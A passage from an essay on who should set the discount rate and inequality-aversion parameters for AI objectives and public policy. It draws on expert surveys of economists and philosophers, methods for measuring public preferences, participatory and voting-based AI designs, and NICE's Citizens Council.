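The law of the instrument also applies to modellers. People who have spent a career adjusting δ and η have usually accepted that a formula using them is a sensible way to treat future generations. Anyone who rejects the formula is unlikely to have gained the experience that Mintz-Woo asks for. He leaves the formula's assumptions to philosophers, but most of the people setting its parameters would already accept those assumptions. Two surveys show how much this could matter.

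### What economists recommend

Drupp and colleagues searched 103 leading economics journals for work on social discounting published between January 2000 and March 2014, and found 627 authors they could contact. By November 2014, 197 of them (31%) had sent usable answers, including 12 who gave only comments. A search like this also finds co-authors who know little about discounting, and those who declined most often cited a lack of expertise.

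Respondents had to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that affect several generations. They gave global values for growth, δ, η and the risk-free interest rate over a period of more than 100 years. They then said how much weight the organisation should put on justice to future generations and how much on market returns. Finally, they recommended a discount rate and gave the lowest and highest rates they could accept. In this scenario, the benefits were already adjusted for risk, so the answers contain no allowance for risky projects.

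The economists' recommended rates ranged from 0 to 10%, with a mean of 2.27% and a median of 2%, below the 3% median in Weitzman's earlier survey of economists in general. The economists were more flexible than this range suggests. Of those surveyed, 77% would accept a rate of 2%, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Fewer would accept Stern's 1.4% (58%) or the 4.5% that Nordhaus favoured by 2008 (31%).

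The experts disagreed more seriously about δ, the rate at which future wellbeing is discounted. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. At 0.5%, wellbeing in 100 years has 61% of the weight of wellbeing today. At 1.1% it has about 33%, and at 8% less than 0.05%.

Only 36 of the economists recommended the discount rate that the Ramsey rule implied from their own parameters. The implied rates averaged 3.48%, well above the 2.27% average they recommended. A designer would value $1 million due in 100 years at about $106,000 using the recommended average, but at about $33,000 using the implied one.

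Some of this gap probably reflects specialist knowledge. A safe future benefit is worth more when growth is uncertain, so a standard extension of the Ramsey rule subtracts ½η(η + 1)σ² from the discount rate, where σ is how much growth typically varies from year to year. With η at 1 and σ at 3.6%, a standard estimate, this lowers the rate by only about 0.13 percentage points. Drupp and colleagues calculate that σ would have to average 11% to explain why 97 economists recommended lower rates than the Ramsey rule implied. Some may have been thinking of rare but severe slumps. Others expected nature to become scarcer and so more valuable, and they recommended rates about one percentage point lower.

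The economists also disagreed about whether to base the discount rate on moral reasons or market returns, though four fifths wanted to use both. Drupp and colleagues estimate that an economist who relied only on market returns would recommend a rate about two percentage points higher than one who relied only on moral reasons. Consulting experts therefore doesn't avoid the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus, because whoever picks the experts can shift the recommended rate.

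Even a distinguished panel can differ from the wider profession. The survey included 11 of the 13 economists on a panel that had advised the US Environmental Protection Agency, and their median rate was 3%. At that rate, the same $1 million would be worth $52,000, compared with $138,000 at the full group's median of 2%. Drupp and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the panel and the rest, but with 11 people they could have detected only a large one.

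The field is small enough that the same specialists appear in several roles. Freeman and Groom, who recommended Britain's new discount rate, were two of the four economists who ran this survey. Their recommended rate is also 2% without its allowance for risk, and its δ of 0.5% equals the survey median.

### The same questions for philosophers

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had published on discounting. They found only 46 such philosophers, of whom 29 (63%) replied between October 2016 and April 2017. Just 15 (52%) of those who replied gave any numbers, compared with 94% of the economists. All but one of the philosophers wrote comments.

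The table shows the mean and median answers, with the number of people who gave each one in brackets.

| Question | Economists: mean, median | Philosophers: mean, median |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1.7%, 1.6% (181) | 1.6%, 1.5% (10) |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 1.1%, 0.5% (180) | 0.9%, 0% (14) |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1.4, 1.0 (173) | 1.4, 1.3 (10) |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.4%, 2.0% (176) | 2.1%, 2.5% (10) |
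| Weight on moral reasons | 61.5%, 70% (182) | 78.5%, 80% (13) |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.3%, 2.0% (181) | 2.3%, 2.4% (11) |
| Lowest acceptable rate | 1.1%, 1.0% (182) | 0.6%, 1.0% (11) |
| Highest acceptable rate | 4.1%, 3.5% (183) | 3.4%, 3.5% (11) |

Both groups recommended an average rate of 2.27%, and ten of the 11 philosophers who answered the question about acceptable rates accepted 2%. The matching averages are striking given the groups' different training, but 11 philosophers are too few to show that the groups really agree. Nesje and colleagues' statistical test did not detect a difference between the recommended rates, but that does not show that there is none. The same test did find that philosophers chose lower values of δ.

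The answers give Mintz-Woo's argument some support. 64% of the philosophers who gave a δ chose zero, the critical value, compared with 25% of the economists. He would expect this from people whose training equips them to defend zero, though they would also choose it if the argument for zero is correct. The philosophers said much less about η, which only one of them discussed in the comments. Yet three of the ten who gave both parameters chose a δ of zero and an η of 2, a value for which Mintz-Woo says there is no philosophical argument.

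*Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, an earlier working paper by Nesje and colleagues, reports that half the philosophers but only 27% of the economists recommended a discount rate equal to their own forecast of the risk-free interest rate. This is odd, because the philosophers put more weight on moral reasons. With so few answers it may be a coincidence, or some philosophers may have borrowed a number from economics when they had none from their own discipline.

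### What the shared average hides

The two groups' discount rates are similar partly because their differences on δ and η offset each other. Among philosophers who gave both parameters, the median δ was 0.075% and the median η was 1.25. The economists' medians were 0.5% and 1. With growth of 1.7% a year, both pairs give a discount rate of 2.2% under the Ramsey rule.

The agreement between philosophers and economists depends on that growth. If growth stops, the philosophers' medians give a discount rate of 0.075% and the economists' give 0.5%, so a benefit of $1 million due in 100 years is worth about $928,000 today at the philosophers' rate and $607,000 at the economists'. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, the rates become about −1.2% and −0.5%. The groups would disagree most if people were getting poorer, which is when later generations' interests would matter most.

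Nesje and colleagues also put both sets of medians into an updated version of Nordhaus's DICE model. The philosophers' parameters gave a carbon price of $219 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 and the economists' gave $227, and in both cases warming reached about 1.4°C by 2100. But no individual philosopher had chosen the median pair. When the researchers ran the model separately for each person and took the median result, the two groups' prices were still close, at $112 and $130, but little more than half as high, and warming reached 1.8°C.

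The comments show larger disagreements. Economists mostly proposed technical extensions that kept the basic formula, such as better ways to handle uncertainty or the scarcity of nature. Philosophers more often wanted a different moral framework. One philosopher would apply a δ of 0% to wrongful harm, such as climate damage, and 3% to everything else. Another thought that people may care more about those close to them, which would justify a positive δ that falls to about zero over a few generations. A single δ can't express either view. An AI planner with one discount factor would treat harm it causes to future people like a benefit it fails to give them, and the philosopher who wanted two rates would reject this whatever the discount factor was.

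Some philosophers gave no numbers because they rejected the exercise. One called the approach "fundamentally wrong-headed", and another refused to answer because the questions presupposed a misleading way to think about long-term problems. The survey's average of 2.27% therefore leaves out some of the strongest critics of its approach. A designer who asked philosophers to set a parameter could easily mistake the answers of those willing to give a number for the view of the profession.

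### Experts who doubted that experts should decide

Several respondents objected to being asked at all. One economist wrote that their value judgements shouldn't "play any larger role than anyone else's opinion", and that academics should only explain how the options differ. Another said that experts are not oracles and may have hidden agendas. A third thought that economists belong in the public debate, but that neither they nor a mathematically inclined philosopher would have special expertise in moral questions. This economist wanted people to try different values, look at the results and revise their choice in public.

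A philosopher criticized the survey from the other side. This philosopher thought that philosophers don't understand social discounting well, and feared that any agreement with economists would be poorly informed and would give economists' recommendations more authority than they deserve. The close match between the two groups' averages makes this a serious worry. The averages might match because both groups are right, or because one group has learned from the other what a normal answer looks like.

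Despite these doubts, the surveys are useful because they show which values informed people find defensible. A designer who wanted a δ of 8% would need to explain why almost no specialist agrees. The surveys are better for ruling out extreme values than for choosing among moderate ones. Some of the doubters proposed alternatives. One philosopher suggested that experts, policymakers and members of the public discuss the discount rate together, publish a proposal, hear objections and then meet again to settle it.

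### Experts and AI objectives

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked experts to set a discount factor or a level of inequality aversion for an AI system. The nearest example is *MoReBench (2025)*, which tests how language models reason about moral dilemmas. For this test, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. They weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed each set.

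This shows that experts are willing to assign numerical weights to moral considerations on a large scale. However, the weights are meant for grading a model's reasoning, not for choosing the outcomes it should aim for. When the developers had other experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas, both sides scored about equally well (0.53 and 0.55). A test of reasoning should give that result, but an AI system that has to act also needs a way to choose between the conclusions.

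Some developers derive the weights from language models' judgments instead of asking people. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a formula with weighted criteria to score a language model's responses. The researchers noted that the weights could be set directly or estimated from human preferences, but in their experiments they used three language models guided by a constitution, a written set of principles. Each model ranked possible responses, and the researchers calculated the weights that best predicted its rankings.

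AI research has used the discounting surveys only indirectly. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows (2026)* estimates AI's effect on the climate with a climate-economy model. Its main results use the mean discount rate from a survey of economists, and its checks include the mean rate from philosophers. These rates help people assess AI's effects, but no AI system acts on them.

The surveys would also be hard to apply to an objective like Heitzig and Potham's. It has no overall discount rate, the number on which experts came closest to agreeing, but it needs a discount factor on future power, which works like δ. With yearly steps, the economists' median δ corresponds to a factor of about 0.995 and the philosophers' to 1, which the impatience axiom forbids.

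Inequality aversion is no easier to transfer. The objective's parameter ξ works like η, but applies to a person's number of options instead of their consumption. ξ corresponds to η − 1, so at ξ = 1 an extra option counts a quarter as much for someone with twice as many options, just as an extra pound does at η = 2 for someone with twice the consumption. The economists' median η of 1 would therefore put ξ at zero, which the axioms also forbid. A ξ of 3, at which no gain to seven other people can make up for one person losing their last choice, would correspond to an η of 4, far above either group's median. But the experts were thinking about money, so their answers don't show how they would distribute freedom of choice.

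In an earlier version of the objective, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power (2025)*, the designers set ξ to 1 themselves. Economists have spent decades adjusting δ and η and observing the results, but hardly anyone except the designers has worked with ξ. Under Mintz-Woo's test of expertise, the decision would therefore stay with the designers for now.

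## The case for measuring the public's preferences

One economist surveyed about discounting wrote that their value judgements should count for no more than anyone else's. If that is right, a government or an AI designer should find out what everyone else thinks. Economists call the principle behind this consumer sovereignty. Its supporters hold that policy exists to serve people, so it should give them what they want, not what an official or a philosopher thinks they ought to want. An expert may know more than a bus driver about growth or the climate but has no better claim to say how much next year matters compared with this one.

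Supporters add that no one can observe the preferences of people who don't exist yet. An official who claims to speak for people born in 2150 can't check what they would want, and may be putting forward her own values. People alive today also care about their children and grandchildren, so their preferences already include some concern for later generations.

Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, start from this view, which they describe as widely held among cost-benefit analysts. They ask whether the British government's parameters match the preferences its citizens reveal through their behaviour. Dong, Tol and Wang (2024), in *Towards a representative social cost of carbon*, make a related complaint about experts, whose ethical values they believe differ systematically from those of the world's population.

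### Interest rates, taxes and surveys

Economists can infer preferences from interest rates because people choose how much to borrow and save. Suppose savings earn 3% a year after inflation. A woman who would give up £100 today for £101 next year has a reason to save more. As she saves, she has less to spend now, so each remaining pound matters more to her, and she stops when it would take £103 next year to make her give up another £100. Millner and Heal show that if everyone can borrow and lend freely, everyone ends up at this point, however patient they were to begin with. The interest rate then measures how they all value money now against money later.

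Economists estimate η from how spending responds to changes in the interest rate. People with a high η dislike uneven consumption, so a higher return on savings hardly changes when they spend. Groom and Maddison found in British data from 1975 to 2011 that consumption per head grew about 0.63 percentage points faster for each percentage point increase in the real interest rate. Their estimate of η is the inverse of that figure, about 1.6.

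The main objection is that many people can't borrow or save as they like. A family with no savings and no credit spends what it earns, whatever it would prefer. Market rates also differ. Millner and Heal cite research on homes in Britain and Singapore, where buyers can pay for a long lease or for permanent ownership. The price difference implies a discount rate of about 2.6% for benefits more than a century away, although property returns about 6% a year on average. A benefit of $1 million due in 100 years is worth about $77,000 today at the lower rate and $2,900 at the higher one.

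Income tax offers another source of evidence, because governments have to defend it to voters. The usual method assumes that taxes follow a principle of John Stuart Mill's, that every taxpayer should make an equal sacrifice of wellbeing. Since a pound matters less to richer people, they have to give up more pounds to make the same sacrifice, and η determines how many more. If η is the same at every income, the principle gives a simple formula:

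η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ ln(1 − average tax rate)

A person's average rate is the share of her income that she pays in tax, and her marginal rate is the share she pays on her next pound. If the average rate is 20% and the marginal rate is 30%, η is ln(0.7) ÷ ln(0.8), or about 1.6. A flat tax makes the two rates equal and implies an η of 1. A tax that takes the same sum from everyone has a marginal rate of zero and implies an η of 0.

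Groom and Maddison applied the formula to 134 observations of earnings groups from nine British tax years between 2000 and 2010. They got an η of 1.5 when they weighted groups by number of taxpayers, and 1.3 when they weighted them equally. They then combined the tax and savings estimates with others based on food spending, insurance and reported wellbeing. Their best overall estimate was 1.5, and they could reject the value of 1 that the Treasury was using. At 2% growth, raising η from 1 to 1.5 adds one percentage point to the discount rate. Groom later co-wrote the review that recommended an η of 1.25.

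The tax method assumes that taxes impose equal sacrifices, which nobody can test because measuring a sacrifice requires a value of η. Equal sacrifice is also a disputed principle of justice, and a government that wanted the smallest total sacrifice would take far more from the rich. The method therefore infers one value judgement from the tax tables by assuming another. Governments may also keep top rates down because they fear high earners will work less, in which case the formula understates how much society dislikes inequality.

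Researchers can ask people about inequality directly. For *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people in Britain, with quotas for age, sex and party support. Participants read about five imaginary lives, from the best, with a job the person loved and a close family, to the worst, with poor health, loneliness and money trouble.

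Participants first chose between living one of these lives for certain and taking a medical gamble that could leave them better or worse off. Then they imagined being a policymaker choosing between a policy that would give everybody the same life and one that would give some people a better life and others a worse one. They would live under the policy themselves, without knowing which group they would be in. If participants refused a gamble, the researchers offered it again with a smaller chance of the worse outcome, from one in two down to one in a million.

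Excluding the gambles that involved death, the median participant gave a step down to a worse life 2.2 times the weight of a step up when choosing for themselves, and 4 times when choosing for society. Most participants (73%) were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. Cooper and colleagues found no link between inequality aversion and political views.

The usual objection to surveys is that respondents lose nothing by misjudging their own preferences, whereas savers who do so may run short of money. Some respondents barely try. The results can also depend heavily on how a question is worded and how researchers interpret the answers. Average life satisfaction in Britain was 7.45 out of 10. On one of Cooper and colleagues' calculations, the median participant would have been equally happy with a society where everyone scored 5.69, a loss of 1.76 points for the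 sake of equality. When the researchers used an estimate from earlier work to correct for people's tendency to treat very small probabilities as larger than they are, the largest loss in any of their calculations was 0.74 points.

### Impatience about one's own life

Someone who takes £100 today over £110 next year may be short of money, worried about her health or weak-willed. Her choice doesn't show that she thinks people born next year matter less than people born this year. Her preference about when good things happen in her own life is separate from her view of what society owes to people who live later. Dong and colleagues have to treat the two as proportional because their data from 76 countries measure people's patience about their own affairs, and they acknowledge this as a flaw.

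Millner and Heal use a simple model of families to show why today's preferences can't determine how much weight a planner should give to future people. If a parent gives her child's wellbeing half the weight of her own, a planner who counts only the parent's preferences will do the same. If the planner also gives the child's preferences a weight of 0.2, the child's wellbeing counts for 0.5 through the parent and 0.2 directly, or 0.7 in total. Giving any weight to the preferences of people not yet born makes the planner more patient than the people now alive.

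A critic could say that this counts the child twice. But a planner who ignored the parent's concern for the child and weighted them equally would count the child's wellbeing at 1, which is more patient still.

People's behaviour also fails to reveal some preferences they form later in life. A woman of 60 may wish she had saved more at 30, but she can't go back and do it. Millner and Heal report that the economists Caplin and Leahy found plausible conditions under which people's market choices are the most impatient of all the efficient ways to balance the preferences of their earlier and later selves.

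Supporters of consumer sovereignty often call it paternalistic to set δ at zero when most people are impatient. Millner and Heal accept that a planner who does this may be imposing a moral view, but reply that how people behave doesn't settle how society ought to decide. The charge is also weak when impatience harms someone else. Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, such as by stopping a man from smoking, so it isn't paternalistic to stop his impatience from deciding how much flooding his great-grandchildren will suffer.

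Researchers can still survey the public about the social discount rate, but they should ask what society owes to people who live later, not how long respondents would wait for a cheque. The same care applies to AI systems that learn from their users' behaviour. If a user always picks the fastest delivery, a shopping assistant can learn something about her own goals, but a water company can't use that choice to decide how its planning system should weigh a burst pipe fifty years from now.

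### Letting people report preferences over the objective

Designers of AI systems often ask people what they want to receive, but not how the system should balance one person's wants against another's. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose asking both. In the usual approach, people report how much they value each item, and the system divides the items to maximize total value. In theirs, people also report how much they dislike having less than others (α) and how much they dislike having more (β). The system subtracts a penalty for each kind of inequality from the value each person receives, then maximizes the total of these adjusted values.

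Suppose a city has 90 hours of home help a week for two residents, and each hour is worth 10 to Ana and 8 to Ben. The usual approach gives Ana all 90 hours, for a total value of 900. Suppose also that Ana reports a β of 0.05 and Ben an α of 0.05. If Ana gets everything, each loses 0.05 × 900 = 45 points to inequality, and the total is 810. An equal division of value gives Ana 40 hours and Ben 50, so each gets 400 and the total is 800, which means Ana still gets all the help. But if both report 0.06, giving her everything scores 792, and the system switches to the equal division.

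The switch happens when the two numbers add up to about 0.11. A small error in either report could therefore determine whether Ben gets 50 hours of help or none.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the share of total value lost grows at most in proportion to people's inequality aversion, however many people take part. In the example, the loss is 11%. But if a designer insists on a division in which nobody prefers anyone else's share, the loss can grow with the number of people until almost all the value is gone. One person can still lose a great deal under the participatory approach. If 100 people want much the same things and the usual approach gives nearly everything to one of them, that person could be left with about a hundredth of what she had.

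The work is theoretical and assumes that people can put numbers on their aversion to inequality. They would also have reasons to misreport it, since Ben can get more help by exaggerating how much he minds having less. Shirali and colleagues discuss ways to encourage honest answers, but an honest answer can also hurt Ben. If he has grown used to having little and reports an α of 0.01, he gets no help unless Ana's β is above about 0.1. The designer also still makes some value judgements, including which objectives people can choose from and whether everyone's adjusted score counts equally.

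### Voting on a rule that an AI system designed

People may find it easier to judge results than to report numbers. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea. Researchers at DeepMind trained a system to find a way of sharing out money that people would vote for.

Four people played an investment game together. In each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same number, from 2 to 10. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then determined each player's share of it.

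The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed and voted. They then trained the AI system to find the sharing rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which one to play under again for more money.

| Rival | How it shared the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
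|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 54.5% |
| Human referees | As people trained for about an hour thought best | 62.4% |

The AI's rule was closest to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared in the most unequal games, where it won 47.4% of the votes.

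The designers didn't have to choose a level of inequality aversion, but they did choose to follow the majority, and they acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". The votes give some reason for concern. When players started with unequal amounts, about three quarters of the poorer players voted for the AI's rule over the libertarian rule, but only about a fifth of the richest did. The researchers thought the problem less serious in this case because disadvantaged people outnumber advantaged ones in real economies too, but that wouldn't protect a poor minority in a town where most people are well off.

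Another of their experiments suggests that the majority treated the richest player fairly because they needed that player's money. They trained a second system on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal games, its rule paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and overall 57.2% of people preferred the original rule. A majority would not have the same reason to be fair to people who have nothing to withhold, such as those too ill to work or not yet born.

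The votes are also weak evidence of what people think is fair. Players stood to earn more money under the rule they chose, so their votes may mostly reflect which rule had paid them better.

### Learning inequality aversion from choices

Researchers can also infer a person's inequality aversion from choices she makes on behalf of others. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies a family of formulas that differ in one parameter, which can be expressed as inequality aversion. At 0, only the total benefit matters. At 1, the formula multiplies people's benefits together instead of adding them up, and at very high values only the worst-off person counts.

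Suppose an official can give two people 9 and 1 units of benefit, or 4 units each. The two options are equally good at an inequality aversion of 0.5, so if she picks the equal one, her inequality aversion is above 0.5. Next, the equal option is reduced to 3 units each, which is as good as 9 and 1 at an inequality aversion of 1. If she now picks the unequal option, her inequality aversion is between 0.5 and 1. More questions like these narrow the range.

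Pardeshi and colleagues prove that a fairly small number of the official's choices is enough to predict later ones, if the weight of each person affected is known. Going from a thousand people to a million roughly doubles the number of choices needed. If the official picks the wrong option 10% of the time, the proof requires about 1.6 times as many choices as it would without errors, and at 40% it requires 25 times as many.

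To test the method, the researchers used estimates of how 18 people involved with an American food charity valued different places to send donations. They set the inequality aversion themselves and simulated the choices, so the test doesn't show what real officials value. With enough data, the method predicted the simulated choices well. It recovered the inequality aversion parameter less consistently when the true value was 2.62 than when it was −0.62, which favours inequality. The researchers suggest that changing the parameter makes less difference to the predictions when aversion is high.

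This could be a problem for Heitzig and Potham's objective, whose inequality parameter ξ has to be positive. If a person's benefit is the number of options she has, a positive ξ means an inequality aversion above 1, and people's choices may reveal less about their aversion in that range. Researchers might therefore be able to predict most survey answers and still not know whether ξ should be 1 or 3. But that difference determines whether two other people's gains can ever make up for one person losing her last choice.

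A system that learns from past decisions can also reproduce their faults. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, discusses systems that learned objectives from people's judgements about food donations and kidney transplants. He finds them promising, partly because people may more readily accept a system they helped to shape. But he also cites a Seattle committee that chose who would get kidney dialysis in the 1960s and relied heavily on patients' economic status. An AI system trained on its decisions would probably have learned to favour richer patients.

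*When to Ask a Question* (2026) examines when a generative AI tool should ask its user for more information and when it should answer. The best policy depends partly on whether the designer wants the highest average benefit across users or more protection for the users the tool serves worst. A single inequality-aversion parameter sets that balance, and a survey of the public could supply its value.

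Developers who want to use such a parameter also need to know how different answers affect different people. They often collect this information by showing people two answers and asking which is better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews proofs that, even in simplified models, developers can't use one such comparison per person to work out which answer a more egalitarian objective should favour. Suppose half of one group prefers answer A to B, and half of another group prefers C to D. A developer can't tell whether a chatbot that gives A and C would please most people some of the time or the same people every time. Two comparisons per person are enough under some conditions, and in a related model it is enough to ask each person to pick the best of three answers.

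Looking for one fixed number may also be a mistake. With a constant level of inequality aversion, someone who prefers 9 and 1 units to 4 each must also prefer 900 and 100 to 400 each. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) develops formulas without this requirement, which allow a person to accept inequality when the stakes are small and reject it when they are large, or the reverse. If people's preferences do change with the stakes, a survey about small sums of money could give the wrong inequality aversion for an AI system that allocates hospital beds.

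## The case for citizen deliberation

People usually answer survey questions about inequality alone, in a minute or two, and can't ask anyone what a number would mean in practice. A mini-public, a small group of citizens usually chosen partly by lot, gets time and help before it answers.

Supporters of mini-publics argue that people should have a say in the value judgements that govern their lives, and that people judge better after evidence and discussion than on a first reaction.

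### From invitation to recommendation

According to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, organisers have to define the question, set a budget and timetable, and decide whom to involve. They usually invite people at random and pick a group from those who accept, using quotas so that it resembles the population. The members read a briefing, question speakers who hold different views, and talk in small groups. They then vote or write recommendations, and the body that convened them decides what to do with the result.

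Participants in a deliberative poll also get a briefing and discuss it, but they don't have to agree on anything. Each person then fills in a questionnaire, and the organisers report the answers.

In 2002 NICE, which advises the health service, set up the Citizens Council, a standing mini-public. Charlton (2019), in *NICE and Fair?*, notes that NICE had acknowledged that it had "no particular legitimacy" to determine the social values of the people the health service serves. Haslam (2016), in *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*, describes how the Council worked when he chaired NICE. It had 30 members, who largely matched the British population and met for two days at a time. Topics usually came from NICE's advisory committees, when their work raised a value judgement. Members heard from experts who disagreed and did exercises to examine their own views. NICE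 published their report for comment, and its Board then decided how to use the findings. The Council had no part in decisions on individual treatments.

### Having a say

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines whether the public has a better claim than experts to choose the values of AI systems, starting from moral uncertainty. If a designer could prove that inequality aversion (η) should be 1.5, the proof would be enough to answer anyone who objected. Nobody has such a proof, and reasonable people disagree. Supporters of democratic methods hope to justify the choice politically instead, on the grounds that the people affected by it helped to make it.

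Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to order meat, it restricts what its user can do, and the people who wrote its rules may be coercing her through it. Supporters have to show that an AI system's rules can coerce people, that this coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts have no other way to deal with it.

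Whether the user is coerced depends on her alternatives. If she can easily switch to another assistant or walk to a butcher, she is no worse off than a customer of a vegan supermarket. Steingrüber and Baum point out that experts could therefore avoid coercion without consulting anyone, as long as people can always choose between AI systems with different values.

Letting people choose between competing systems works better for shopping assistants than for the systems where discount rates and inequality aversion matter most. A household that dislikes how its water company's planning system treats poor districts can't switch to another network. A patient who depends on the health service can't choose different rules for spending its budget. The case for giving people a say is strongest when they can't switch systems.

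Experts might also justify their choice with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. One such rule weights each moral view by how likely it is to be right, then picks the action with the best weighted score. An expert who thinks a pure time preference (δ) of 0 and one of 1% are equally likely to be right would give wellbeing in 100 years a weight of about 0.68, the average of its weights under the two views (1 and 0.37). An expert who was 90% sure of 0 rather than 1% would give it 0.94. Setting these probabilities is itself a moral judgement, so the rule doesn't settle who should set them.

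Democratic procedures also rest on a value judgement, that everyone should have an equal vote, and Steingrüber and Baum ask what justifies it to someone who reasonably rejects it. They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on principles too weak to regulate an AI system. The first problem doesn't clearly favour experts, since somebody also has to decide who counts as an expert. The second is more serious for normative parameters, because an objective function needs a precise value for each one.

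Having a say also can't help people who are not yet born, since no organiser can invite them.

### Judging better

Mini-publics might also make better decisions. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John Nelson argues that people's opinions about a new technology can change quickly as they learn more, while the values behind those opinions stay fairly constant. Deliberation gives people time to work out what their values imply, and he expects the resulting positions to be more stable. This would help designers, who don't want to change a discount factor every few months, though a stable position can still be mistaken.

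If information and reflection improve judgement, economists who have studied discounting for 20 years should judge better than citizens who have studied it for two days. Anyone who prefers the citizens must think they bring something the economists lack.

Citizens might contribute knowledge of their own lives. Steingrüber and Baum find it plausible that experts have biases that disadvantage some groups, and that members of those groups would object if asked. They add that supporters of citizen deliberation have to show this and explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. Knowledge of one's own life also helps less with discount rates, which depend on what society owes to people who live later.

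A group may also make fewer mistakes than its members. Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority voting, describes when this happens. Suppose 25 people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If their judgements are independent, the majority will be right about 85% of the time, and a larger group would do better. If each person has a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 15% of the time.

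Condorcet's jury theorem gives mini-publics limited support. It assumes that members judge independently, which they don't if they hear the same speakers and persuade each other, although discussion may make each of them more likely to be right. Steingrüber and Baum note that experts can vote too. With 25 independent experts who were each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, but the case for giving people a say began with doubt about whether moral questions have one.

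Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient on their own. They divide the work into identifying the reasons that matter, measuring how strong each one is, and combining them. For example, the public could identify the reasons, and experts could add any that were missing. Choosing a normative parameter mostly means measuring strength, the part that NICE's Citizens Council was most reluctant to do.

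### The Citizens Council on discounting

The closest case to choosing a discount rate for an AI system began when NICE provisionally decided against mifamurtide, a treatment for a rare bone cancer that mostly affects children and young people. Charlton explains that the benefits to the children it saved would last for decades, and that discounting them at 3.5% a year helped push the drug's cost relative to its benefits above what NICE normally accepted.

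After public criticism, NICE made an exception to its usual discount rate. Its *Discounting of health benefits in special circumstances* (2011), which took effect on 20 July, allowed committees to discount health benefits at 1.5% if a treatment restored health substantially and its effects lasted a very long time, normally at least 30 years. Costs would still be discounted at 3.5%.

The exception could reverse a decision. Suppose a treatment costs £1 million at the start and gives a child one extra QALY (a year in full health) every year for 60 years. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the benefit is worth about 25 QALYs, at £40,000 each, which is above NICE's usual limit of £20,000 to £30,000. At 1.5%, it is worth about 39 QALYs, at about £25,000 each.

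In November 2011, four months after making the exception, NICE asked the Citizens Council, "How should NICE assess future costs and health benefits?" The members were from the general public and broadly representative of British adults. At least 20 took part, judging by the only published vote count.

They learned that all public bodies used the Treasury's discount rate of 3.5%, which had three components: the risk of catastrophe, economic growth and time preference. They also heard that a lower rate for health could affect the price NICE should accept per QALY.

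NICE's (2011) summary of the meeting reports that most members thought discounting was legitimate, and most accepted that all three components were relevant to health in principle. Many doubted the Treasury's 2% growth forecast, particularly given the state of the world economy. Citizens have no special authority on forecasts, but cutting expected growth to 1% in the Treasury's formula would have reduced the discount rate to 2.5%. Freeman and Groom later lowered the growth forecast too.

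Members were also puzzled by how discounting affects prevention, which costs money now and brings benefits much later. Speakers replied that most public health measures are so cheap or effective that discounting seldom affects the decision. Whether it does depends on how much a programme costs relative to its benefits. If a programme costs £5,000 per person and gives each person one extra QALY in 40 years, discounting at 3.5% raises its cost to about £20,000 per QALY, which NICE would normally accept. If it costs £10,000 per person, the figure is about £40,000, which NICE normally wouldn't. Members thought it odd that a method could favour treatment over prevention when both the public and professionals favour prevention. If this ever happened, they wanted NICE to do whatever was needed to reach a common-sense conclusion.

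The members had noticed a consequence of discounting they were unwilling to accept. That is a good reason to reconsider the rate, even though an economist could answer that the method isn't flawed, because discounting by definition gives less weight to later benefits. The members also realised that people of different ages might judge discounting differently, depending on whether the rate favoured them.

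Most members wanted NICE to depart from 3.5% for some treatments. According to BioCentury's *NICE rethinking value of long-term benefit*, they voted 19 to 1 to discount costs and benefits differently, leaving the rate for costs unchanged. They suggested lower rates for treatments with high initial costs and benefits lasting over 30 years, and for total cures. NICE's summary adds treatments with very large benefits and, with less agreement, treatments for children. The 30-year figure matches the exception NICE had already made, so members may have taken it from NICE.

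However, they were reluctant to draw up a definitive list, and they didn't choose a rate. They said that deciding which rate to use in which circumstances was "beyond our competence", and left that decision to NICE's committees.

This is evidence against relying on a mini-public alone to choose a discount rate, but it doesn't show that citizens can't choose one. NICE asked an open question that didn't call for a number. The members had only a short meeting to learn an unfamiliar subject, and they knew that a committee of specialists would deal with whatever they left open.

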